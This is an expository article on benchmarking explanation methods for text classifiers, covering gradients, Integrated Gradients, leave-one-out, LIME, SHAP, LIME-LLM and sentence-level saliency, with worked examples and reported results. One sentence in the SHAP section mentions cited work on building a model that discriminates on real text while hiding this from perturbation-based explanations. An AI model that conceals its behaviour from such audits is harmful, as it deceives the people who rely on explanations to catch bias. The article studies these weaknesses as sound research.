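# Benchmarking explanations of text classifiers: sentence-level explanations and attribution methods

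## Text classifiers, explanations and what a comparison measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several predefined categories. Typical uses are sorting film reviews into positive and negative, detecting hate speech in social media posts and categorizing medical abstracts by the patient's condition. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from the millions of numbers in such a network why it gave a text a particular label. Explanation methods try to explain the label by identifying the parts of the text that led to it.

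Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind them, cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order of importance and 0 means no relation. Anyone using an explanation therefore needs to know which method to trust. To find out, researchers have built benchmarks that run several methods on the same classifier and score the results. The benchmarks also disagree, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

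A small invented example helps. Here is a negative film review of 22 words, in four sentences:

- S1: "The cast is excellent."
- S2: "The plot makes no sense and drags for two hours."
- S3: "I saw it on a Tuesday."
- S4: "Avoid it."

### From text to scores

A classifier takes its input as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units it works with. Each token is either a word or a piece of one, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. The tokenizer for BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many text classifiers build on, keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces. It also makes each full stop a token, so the review above comes to at least 26 tokens. When working by hand, it is easier to count each word as one token and leave out the full stops.

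A text classifier takes a text and returns a score for each class. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) denotes the classifier by F, the text by t, the number of classes by K and the highest score by f(t). The text gets the label of the class with the highest score. Many classifiers rescale the scores into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) illustrate this with short film reviews in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. The classifier correctly labels "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative, with a probability of 0.95. It wrongly labels "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive, giving that label a probability of 0.82 and the negative label 0.18. An explanation of the second prediction has to show what pushed the classifier towards "positive", even if the reasons look odd to a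 human reader.

The scores matter more than the label for most of what follows. Deleting one word from a long review seldom changes its label, but it usually changes the score slightly. Many explanation methods, and many tests of them, work by measuring these changes.

### Explaining a single prediction

Some explanations describe a whole model, and others describe only how it treats one class. These benchmarks compare local explanations, each of which covers a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can then check the list against medical knowledge of flu.

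Ribeiro and colleagues add that a feature's importance in one case can differ from its importance overall. For example, "excellent" may be among the best signs of a positive review across a whole dataset, but that alone does not show how much it affected the classification of a review that also contains "makes no sense" and "avoid it".

A local explanation can consist of text from the input or of newly written text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the first kind highlight explanations and the second natural language explanations. For the example review, a highlight explanation could be S2 and S4 copied word for word. A natural language explanation could be "The reviewer disliked the story and warns people off", a sentence that does not appear in the review. A sentence-level explanation, as the term is used here, scores, ranks or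 selects whole sentences of the input, so it is a highlight explanation.

In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), a model selects verbatim sentences from an investigator's report as evidence, and a reader can trace each one to its place in the document. Here, "rationale" means only text selected from the input, although Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, also apply the word to free-form justifications.

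### Scores, rankings and selections

Explanations taken from the input come in three forms. An attribution assigns each unit of the text a number for how much it pushed the classifier towards a given label. A ranking orders the units by importance without giving amounts. A selection, or rationale, picks out some of the units without ordering them.

In *QUACKIE*, a benchmark built from question-answering data, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) note that scores can produce a ranking and a ranking can produce a selection. Sorting the units by score gives the ranking, and keeping the first k gives the selection. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write the attribution as a vector φ and the selection as S_k(φ), the set of the k units with the highest scores. This top-k rule is the most common way to turn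 scores into a selection.

Scores can't be recovered from a ranking, or a ranking from a selection, because each step discards information. If one method gives three sentences the scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the rankings are identical, although the first method puts nearly all the weight on one sentence and the second spreads it out. Going from a ranking to a selection loses the order. Four sentences can be ranked in 24 ways, and a selection of two fits four of those rankings, since the two selected sentences can be in either order, as can the two below them.

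Sorting sentences by score requires deciding whether to take the sign into account. A sentence with a large negative score, meaning that it pushed the classifier away from the label, ranks at the bottom if the sign counts and near the top if only the size does.

All this limits what a benchmark can compare. A selector, a model trained to choose the text on which it bases its prediction, may supply no scores. To compare it with an attribution method, a researcher has to reduce the attribution to a selection and choose a value of k. Attributions from different methods are not directly comparable either, because, as Rychener and colleagues point out, their scores mean different things. One method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token, while another adds up effects along a path from an "empty" text to the real one.

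### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which benchmarks usually measure by how well it matches what people regard as good evidence.

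A classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined shows that a faithful explanation can be implausible. It sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of messages held back from training. When they applied LIME to one prediction, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" was useful to the classifier because it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that highlights "Posting" is implausible as an argument about religion, but it seems to be a faithful account of what the classifier used. If the explanation had highlighted "God" and "belief" instead, most readers would have found it sensible and kept trusting a classifier that relied on headers.

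Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, add that such explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

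Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness. If people already understood how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not depend on correct labels supplied by people, because those labels show what the model ought to do, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Several benchmarks do not meet this strict standard.

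Some evidence also suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured both faithfulness and agreement with words that people had marked, and found that high values on one did not reliably occur with high values on the other.

Both qualities are matters of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Sun lists a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. An explanation can be useful without being faithful.

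### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark of explanation methods consists of a fixed classifier, the methods being compared, a common unit of text, a test, a ground truth and a random baseline. The choice of each can change which method scores highest or whether its lead is meaningful.

Every explanation method is applied to a particular classifier, and its results can depend on which one. Atanasova and colleagues averaged several quality measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, for classifiers of different designs. On film reviews, LIME averaged 0.604 when it explained a BERT classifier. It averaged only 0.233 with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, while random scores did better at 0.343. The LSTM had barely learned the task, which may partly explain LIME's low score. The best-scoring method also differed between the two classifiers, though both were gradient-based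 methods.

One method in the same study multiplies gradients by the input, which produces many numbers per token that researchers must combine into one score. On the BERT classifier for film reviews, the method averaged 0.676 when the researchers took the square root of the sum of squares and 0.432 when they took the mean. Random scores got 0.517. In a benchmark that included only the mean, the method would have looked worse than chance.

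Comparing methods that score tokens with methods that score sentences requires a common unit. Rychener and colleagues turned token scores into sentence scores in two ways, by adding up the scores in each sentence and by taking the highest one. They counted how often each method ranked the correct sentence first. On one of their classifiers, the simple gradient method Saliency got 91.1% with sums and 80.8% with maxima. Integrated Gradients, which adds up effects along a path, rose from 85.9% with sums to 87.1% with maxima, and from third place among the methods to first.

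Whether an explanation counts as successful depends on the test. Common tests of faithfulness include comprehensiveness, which measures how far the class score falls after deleting the top-k text, and sufficiency, which measures how far it falls after keeping only that text. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) reports such conflicts in practice.

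*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares eight explanation methods on one film-review classifier. Saliency came first on one measure meant to capture faithfulness and last on another. The first was a soft version of comprehensiveness, which partly masks tokens instead of deleting them. The second was how steeply the classifier's performance falls as the most important tokens are removed.

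Some tests need a ground truth, which is the standard of correctness. Deletion tests do not, because they use the classifier's own response. The ground truth can come from people, such as evidence marked by annotators, or from labels, as with hybrid documents made by joining texts on different topics. In the comparison by Dhaini and colleagues, SHAP, a method based on game theory, agreed best with human annotators on all three measures. In QUACKIE, where the correct sentence is the one that contains the answer to a question, SHAP reached at most 65.9% on the classifier for which Saliency reached 91.1%. The difference in ground truth is unlikely to fully explain SHAP's contrasting results, because the two benchmarks also differ in data and classifier, and Rychener and colleagues had the resources for only 100 samples per text for SHAP.

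Finally, a random baseline gives the units arbitrary scores to show how much of a result is luck. A random guess at the most important unit of the example review has a one in four chance of being right if the units are sentences, and one in 22 if they are words. A method that works with sentences can therefore look more accurate just because it has fewer units to choose from. On film reviews with the BERT classifier, four of the nine method variants that Atanasova and colleagues tested had lower averages than random scores, which a ranking without the baseline would not have shown.

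## Token attribution: gradients, leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP

Token attribution methods score tokens in two main ways. Gradient methods calculate how the class score would respond to a tiny change in each token, which requires access to the network itself. Perturbation methods delete part of the text, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. They need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on a model available only as an online service.

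In the formulas below, x is the text, T is the number of tokens in it, and f(x) is the classifier's score for the class being explained. This is usually the predicted class, but all the methods in this section can explain any class, and the attribution scores depend on which class is chosen.

### Plain gradients

A neural network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used embeddings of 300 numbers for its topic and sentiment classifiers. The gradient for each number in an embedding is the rate at which the class score f(x) changes as that number changes. If raising the number by 0.001 would raise the score by 0.002, the gradient is 2.

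After the forward pass produces the score, a single backward pass computes the gradient of that score with respect to every token embedding. This makes the plain gradient, which many papers call Saliency, one of the fastest explanations to compute.

In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight on each input, and Madsen and colleagues note that this is clearly a valid explanation. In a neural network, the gradient describes only how the classifier responds to tiny changes around one text, which can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give an example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. Increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.993, so the input clearly matters, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat there.

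A long, angry review can cause saturation in a sentiment classifier, meaning that the negative score is already so close to its maximum that no single word seems to make a difference.

The result also depends on whether f(x) is the raw class score or the probability. The probability of a class rises when its own score rises or when another class's score falls. Poerner and colleagues point out that the gradient of a probability therefore mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others. In their tests, the raw score usually did as well as the probability or better. The main exception was a set of Yelp reviews with only two classes.

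### One number per token

The gradient for a token is a list as long as its embedding, while an attribution needs a single number. One solution is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. Another is the dot product, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. If e_1, e_2 and so on are the numbers in the embedding and g_1, g_2 and so on are their gradients, the formulas are:

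L2 norm = √(g_1² + g_2² + …)

Dot product = e_1·g_1 + e_2·g_2 + …

Squaring removes the signs, so the L2 norm is never negative. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to a token, but not whether the token counts for or against the class. The invented numbers below show this for two words from the example review, using two-number embeddings and "negative" as the class.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Dot product |
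|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | (2, 1) | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0.32 | −0.7 |
| "avoid" | (1, −2) | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.32 | +0.7 |

The L2 norm ranks the two words equally as evidence for "negative". The dot product separates them.

Poerner and colleagues think this explains why the L2 norm did poorly in their tests. In one test, they joined sentences from different Yelp reviews, so a text could contain both praise and complaints, which the L2 norm cannot tell apart. They then checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a review with the predicted label. On one recurrent network, the dot product succeeded 88% of the time and the L2 norm 61%, below the 69% for a randomly chosen word.

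The sign does not always help. Atanasova and colleagues tested the mean on film reviews, which is the dot product divided by the number of embedding dimensions and so ranks a text's tokens in the same order as the dot product. It did much worse than the L2 norm of the same products. Their classifier and measures differed from those in the study where the sign helped, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. One possible reason for the poor result is that noise in the gradients made the sign unreliable enough to hurt the ranking. Sarpong and Commey note that gradients in deep networks can look almost random.

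The dot product is the usual form of the method called gradient times input. It estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. It takes no more compute than the plain gradient, but it doesn't solve saturation. In the one-input example, x is 1, so gradient times input is also 0.034.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It starts from a reference input r, which stands for an "empty" text, and moves in a straight line to the real text x. For each number i in the embeddings, the score is:

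IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂x_i dα

Here α is the position on the line, from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real text. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the first factor is the change from the reference input to the real text. A token's signed score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

The method's main attraction is completeness, meaning that the scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the classifier's score for the text and for the reference input. At any point on the line, f changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all i, of (x_i − r_i) times the gradient for i. Adding up that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both the total change in f and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. In the one-input example, Integrated Gradients gives x the full 0.993.

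Implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at K points along the line, with a forward and a backward pass for each. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 as the typical range for K, and Poerner and colleagues used 50. Too few points undermine completeness. If the points are evenly spaced and the last one is the text itself, the one-input example gives 0.77 with 10 points, 0.94 with 50 and 0.99 with 300. With a single point and a reference input of zeros, the method is the same as gradient times input.

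Users can check whether K is large enough by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(r). A match shows that the calculation has converged, but it doesn't show that the credit has gone to the right tokens. Any other smooth path from r to x would give scores with the same total, but could divide it differently among the tokens.

### The choice of reference input

The scores also depend on the reference input, where the path begins. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x1 × x2, where both inputs are 1. If the reference input is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. If it is (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second changes along the path. Both answers are correct, but they explain the prediction relative to different reference inputs.

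A black or blurred picture is a fairly natural choice for an empty image, though even these cause problems. The choice is less obvious for text. Poerner and colleagues set every embedding to zero. Madsen and colleagues mention padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. An embedding of zeros does not usually correspond to any word, and neither do most points between it and a real embedding. The classifier was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may mean little.

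A reference input is also rarely neutral. Suppose a classifier gives the example review a 0.95 probability of being negative and a row of padding tokens 0.70. The scores then add up to only 0.25, and the other 0.70 goes unexplained. Averaging over many reference inputs drawn from the training data reduces the dependence on a single choice, but it multiplies the computation by the number of inputs.

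Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference input from zeros to an average input could reverse the sign of most scores. A benchmark result for Integrated Gradients therefore applies only to the reference input and number of steps used.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the simplest perturbation method. It removes one token, runs the classifier again and uses the fall in the score as that token's attribution:

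Score of token j = f(x) − f(x without token j)

Leave-one-out takes T + 1 runs for a text of T tokens, one for the full text and one for each token, so the 22-word example review needs 23. The method can either delete the token or replace it with a neutral placeholder. Poerner and colleagues call these omission and occlusion. In a task that depended on grammar, occlusion did better on single words, possibly because a placeholder disturbs the sentence less than a missing word.

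The main weakness of leave-one-out is that it can underrate redundant words. The example review contains several complaints about the film, so removing "avoid" still leaves "makes no sense" and "drags". Each complaint may get an attribution near zero because the others are enough to keep the classifier's negative score high. Poerner and colleagues also removed runs of three and seven words and averaged the effect over all runs containing a given word. This helps when the redundant words are close together, but not when they are in different sentences.

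Words that depend on each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.7, and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.4. The two scores add up to 1.1, although the phrase raises the probability by only 0.3 compared with the empty text. Leave-one-out counts the effect of the combination twice, once in each word's score.

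### LIME

LIME also removes text, but it removes many different combinations of tokens and looks for the simple formula that best fits the results. It works in four steps:

1. Draw a large number of random masks. A mask z contains a 1 for each token to keep and a 0 for each token to delete.
2. Run the classifier on each shortened text to obtain f(z).
3. Give each shortened text a weight π(z), which is higher the more the text resembles the original. For text, LIME bases this on the cosine distance between the two sets of words.
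4. Fit a linear model that predicts f(z) from the mask. Its coefficients are the token scores.

In the version with a squared error, the fitting step chooses the coefficients w_0, w_1, …, w_T that minimise:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w_0 − w_1·z_1 − … − w_T·z_T)² + penalty

The penalty discourages complicated explanations. A common choice sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of important words.

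The "not bad" example shows how much the weights matter. If all four possible masks count equally and there is no penalty, "not" scores 0.30 and "bad" scores 0.00. If the full phrase has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the scores become 0.54 and 0.24. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.7 and 0.4. The kernel width controls how quickly the weights fall as words are removed, so it partly determines what LIME's scores measure.

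LIME runs the classifier once for each mask and doesn't need access to gradients. Poerner and colleagues used 3,000 samples per text in a variant called LIMSSE, where each sample keeps a random sequence of one to six consecutive words instead of scattered ones. This suits classifiers sensitive to word order. LIMSSE can work with a classifier that returns only a label, but it did consistently better when it used the numerical scores.

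Repeated runs of LIME on the same text can give different answers because each run draws new masks. The 22-word review has 2^22 possible masks, or about 4.2 million, and 3,000 samples cover less than 0.1% of them. Two tokens with similar effects can easily swap places between runs. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the order of those tokens still depends on the seed. More samples reduce the variation but take more computation. Two people who choose different kernel widths or penalties can also get different results, and extra samples don't remove that difference.

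*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ran LIME with 30 random seeds and compared its scores with words that people had marked. The average result for each dataset was stable, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.003 or less. But averages over 50 texts can hide large changes in individual explanations, which are what people read.

### SHAP

SHAP scores tokens using a method from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a game's winnings among players who earned them jointly. In SHAP, the tokens are the players and a set of tokens is a coalition. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the classifier's score when only the tokens in S are present.

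A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that token is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens one at a time. In the "not bad" example, "not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it comes first and by +0.7 if it comes after "bad", for an average of 0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference in probability between the full phrase and the empty text. The zero for "bad" is less satisfying, because the word has a strong effect in either order and a single number cannot show that this effect reverses after "not".

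The general formula groups the orders by which tokens come before token j:

φ_j = Σ [|S|! × (T − |S| − 1)! / T!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before j in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only division in which the values add up to the total, tokens with identical effects get equal values, a token that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of their separate values. This is a stronger mathematical basis than LIME has, but it doesn't specify what it means for a token to be absent. A user can delete the token, replace it with a mask token or fill the gap with other plausible words, and each choice defines a different game with different Shapley values.

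The exact calculation requires the classifier's score for every coalition. Each token is either present or absent, so a text of T tokens has 2^T coalitions. At 1,000 runs per second, the 22-word review would take about 70 minutes. Each extra word doubles the time, so a 40-word review would take about 35 years.

Kernel SHAP, the best-known approximation, uses a sample of coalitions and fits a linear model, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights:

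π(z) = (T − 1) / [C(T, |z|) × |z| × (T − |z|)]

Here |z| is the number of tokens kept and C(T, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many tokens from T. With these weights and all 2^T coalitions, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME gives high weight only to texts close to the original, whereas this formula also gives high weight to nearly empty ones. For the 22-word review, a coalition of 1 or 21 words gets about 185,000 times the weight of a coalition of 11. The full and empty texts get infinite weight, so the fitted model must match the classifier exactly on both.

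Kernel SHAP's results can also vary between runs because it samples coalitions. Partition SHAP skips most coalitions by working through a hierarchy of token groups. According to its documentation, this reduces the number of model runs from 2^T to about T², or 484 for the example review.

A weakness of both LIME and SHAP is that they explain the classifier using its behaviour on altered text, which may differ from its behaviour on real text. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that someone could exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real text but not on the kind of input these methods produce.

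### Costs compared

The table compares the methods on the example review.

| Method | Access needed | Runs for the 22-word review | Do the scores add up to the change from the empty text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward | No |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward | Only if the classifier is linear |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Typically 20 to 300 forward and backward | Yes, with enough steps |
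| Leave-one-out | Outputs | 23 forward | Not in general |
| LIME | Outputs | 1 forward per sample, often thousands | Not in general |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 4,194,304 forward | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | 1 forward per sampled coalition | Yes |
| Partition SHAP | Outputs | About 484 forward | Yes |

The last column is about arithmetic. Scores can add up perfectly and still give a poor account of what the classifier used.

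### Preferences for certain words and positions

An explanation method may have its own biases, such as favouring the first word of a text or its punctuation. These are hard to detect on real data, where the first word may really matter. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, December 2025) avoided this problem by using texts that contained nothing to learn.

The researchers built three artificial datasets. The first consisted of random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops, the second of random sequences of full stops and commas, and the third of different punctuation marks in random order. Every text in the first two was 20 tokens long. They assigned each text one of two labels at random, so neither the tokens nor their positions carried any information about the label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on 8,000 texts from each dataset, with ten random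 seeds. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance on new texts.

Kamp and colleagues then applied six methods to 1,000 test texts and recorded which token each method ranked first. Over many texts, a method with no positional bias should rank each position first about equally often. They measured how far each method deviated from this on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of dataset and model. On the full stops and commas, it scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it very often chose the first token. LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07 on the same data, and Integrated Gradients 0.11 and 0.16. In the sixth combination, ModernBERT on mixed punctuation, Partition SHAP had the strongest preference, at only 0.10.

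Token preferences followed a less regular pattern. With ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients selected full stops more often than commas (0.10), while the plain gradient hardly distinguished between them (0.01). On mixed punctuation, however, the plain gradient had by far the strongest token preference, at 0.56 compared with 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. On average, ModernBERT's position preferences were equal to or weaker than BERT's, but its token preferences were stronger on all three datasets.

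Despite these results, the plain gradient may have been right. A classifier trained on random labels still produces scores, and if those scores depend on the first token, even for no good reason, an explanation that highlights that token is faithful. Kamp and colleagues reply that a preference coming entirely from the classifier should appear in every method, and it did not. This is good evidence that the attribution method contributes to the preference, but it can't show how much, since the methods measure different things.

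The effect was much smaller on real text. In a second experiment, classifiers had to recognise whether a text described causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders of them. The top token should therefore fall in each position equally often. Both classifiers scored above 0.98 on F1, a common measure of accuracy. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. With ModernBERT, the preference was only 0.01 to 0.03 in non-causal texts, but in causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. Strong preferences may therefore mainly be a problem when the classifier has little real evidence.

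### Fluent rewrites instead of broken text

LIME deletes random words, turning "The movie was bad" into fragments such as "movie bad", and fits a linear model to the classifier's scores for these fragments. Those scores may be unreliable because the classifier learned from normal sentences. Mihaila and colleagues published a possible solution, LIME-LLM, in January 2026. It keeps LIME's masks and linear model but has a large language model fill the gaps with new words.

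For each mask, the language model writes one text, which must copy the kept words exactly and replace the others. Half of the texts should preserve the predicted label, and half should push the classifier towards a different one. Because each text belongs to one mask, the linear model can still connect changes in the score to particular words. This would be harder with free paraphrasing, which would change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once. LIME often needs thousands of texts per explanation, while LIME-LLM uses only 20 and weights them by similarity in meaning as well as shared words.

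The researchers tested it on BERT classifiers that detect sentiment in sentences from film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They used 50 correctly classified texts from each dataset and compared the token scores with words that people had marked as evidence. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores get about 0.5. The second measure, PR-AUC, depends more on whether the highest scores go to marked words.

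| Method | SST-2: ROC-AUC / PR-AUC | HateXplain: ROC-AUC / PR-AUC | CoLA: ROC-AUC / PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

LIME-LLM had the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, with gains over LIME of 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. The last two gains are so large largely because LIME scored very low on those datasets. The gains over Partition SHAP were 29%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

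LIME scored well below 0.5 on HateXplain and CoLA. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to broken text, but unreliable scores should pull the result towards 0.5. On CoLA, LIME ranked the marked words so consistently low that reversing its order would give about 0.745, more than any method in the table. A sign error could explain this, for example if the scores explained "grammatical" when the classifier had predicted "ungrammatical". It could also explain the 0.510 on SST-2, where half the texts are positive and half negative, so such errors would roughly cancel out. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to read too much into the percentages.

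Integrated Gradients still had the best PR-AUC on SST-2 and HateXplain. Mihaila and colleagues explain that it concentrates on single words, as the human annotators often did, while LIME-LLM spreads importance over whole phrases. On SST-2, Integrated Gradients' ROC-AUC was only 0.016 lower than LIME-LLM's, a small gap for a test of 50 texts. The LIME-LLM results in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, both below Integrated Gradients.

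A more basic problem is that the comparison measures plausibility, so it can't show whether LIME-LLM's explanations describe the classifier more accurately. LIME-LLM focuses on words that seem likely to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and its language model has learned which words people associate with praise or abuse. This could bring the explanations closer to human judgement without making them more accurate. LIME-LLM is also slow, taking almost 58 minutes to produce the 150 explanations, or about 23 seconds each.

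### Decoder-only language models

BERT reads the whole text and has a separate output for each class. Decoder-only models, such as Llama and most chatbots, generate text one token at a time. To use one as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the review and asks for the answer "Positive" or "Negative". The class score is the model's score for the label word as the next token, and any of the gradient methods can explain that score. The attribution also covers the instructions in the prompt, which may affect the answer as much as the review does. If the answer is longer than one token, the method has to repeat the calculation for each token and combine the results, and noise can build up.

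Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce a gradient method for these models called Grad-ELLM. It uses attention, the mechanism by which each layer of the model combines information from earlier tokens. In an attention layer, every token j has a list of numbers v_j, its value vector, and a weight λ_j for how relevant it is to the next token. The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by their weights. Grad-ELLM calculates the gradient w_c of the label word's score with respect to each number c in that output. The token's score in the layer is then:

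H_j = max(0, Σ_c w_c × λ_j × v_jc)

Grad-ELLM combines these scores over several layers. It replaces the usual attention weights with rescaled ones, because the usual weights concentrate on very few tokens. The maximum in the formula sets negative scores to zero, so the method shows which words supported "Negative" but not which ones counted against it. This is a milder form of the sign problem, because contrary evidence isn't mistaken for support.

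Grad-ELLM has a clear advantage in speed. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 0.32 seconds per text, compared with 0.63 for gradient times input, 6.45 for Integrated Gradients with 16 steps, and 45.2 for Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that blanks out tokens inside the model one at a time. Integrated Gradients may need more than 16 steps, since 16 would recover only 0.85 of the 0.993 in the one-input example above.

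Grad-ELLM's accuracy is less clear. On average, it came first of nine methods when Huang and Chan removed the text it scored highly, but not when they kept that text and removed the rest. They also chose its number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures as in the comparison. Even with this advantage, its average lead on Mistral, the other model in the main comparison, was only 0.520 to 0.517.

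## Explanations made of whole sentences

Token scores can be hard to read. If the highest-scoring tokens in the example review are "no", "drags" and "it", a reader can't tell what the reviewer disliked. Scoring whole sentences keeps the words in context. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a negative film review in which "worst" was a key word. The highlighted sentence showed that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay.

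One way to score a sentence is to run a token-level method and combine the scores of the sentence's tokens. A more direct way is to delete the whole sentence and measure how the classifier's output changes. The two can give different results for the same text and classifier.

### The first salient sentences

The idea goes back to a network with a separate vector for each sentence. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, built a film-review classifier with two levels. The first level turns the words of each sentence into a vector of 360 numbers, and the second combines these vectors into one for the whole review. This makes it possible to apply gradient times input to sentences in the same way as to tokens:

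Score of sentence i = δ_i · v_i

Here v_i is the sentence's vector, and δ_i is the gradient of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) with respect to that vector. One backward pass computes the gradients needed to score every sentence. Denil and colleagues calculated the loss as if the correct label were the opposite of the predicted one, so each sentence's score estimates how strongly it affects the loss for that opposite label.

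In a follow-up paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) tested whether the top sentences preserved a review's sentiment. They trained a simple word-based classifier on full IMDB film reviews, then tested it on the extracted sentences alone. Its accuracy was 83.0% on full reviews, 81.7% on the top two sentences of each, and 74.5% on two random sentences. Accuracy was only 68.6% on the first and last sentences, perhaps because many reviews open with where the writer saw the film.

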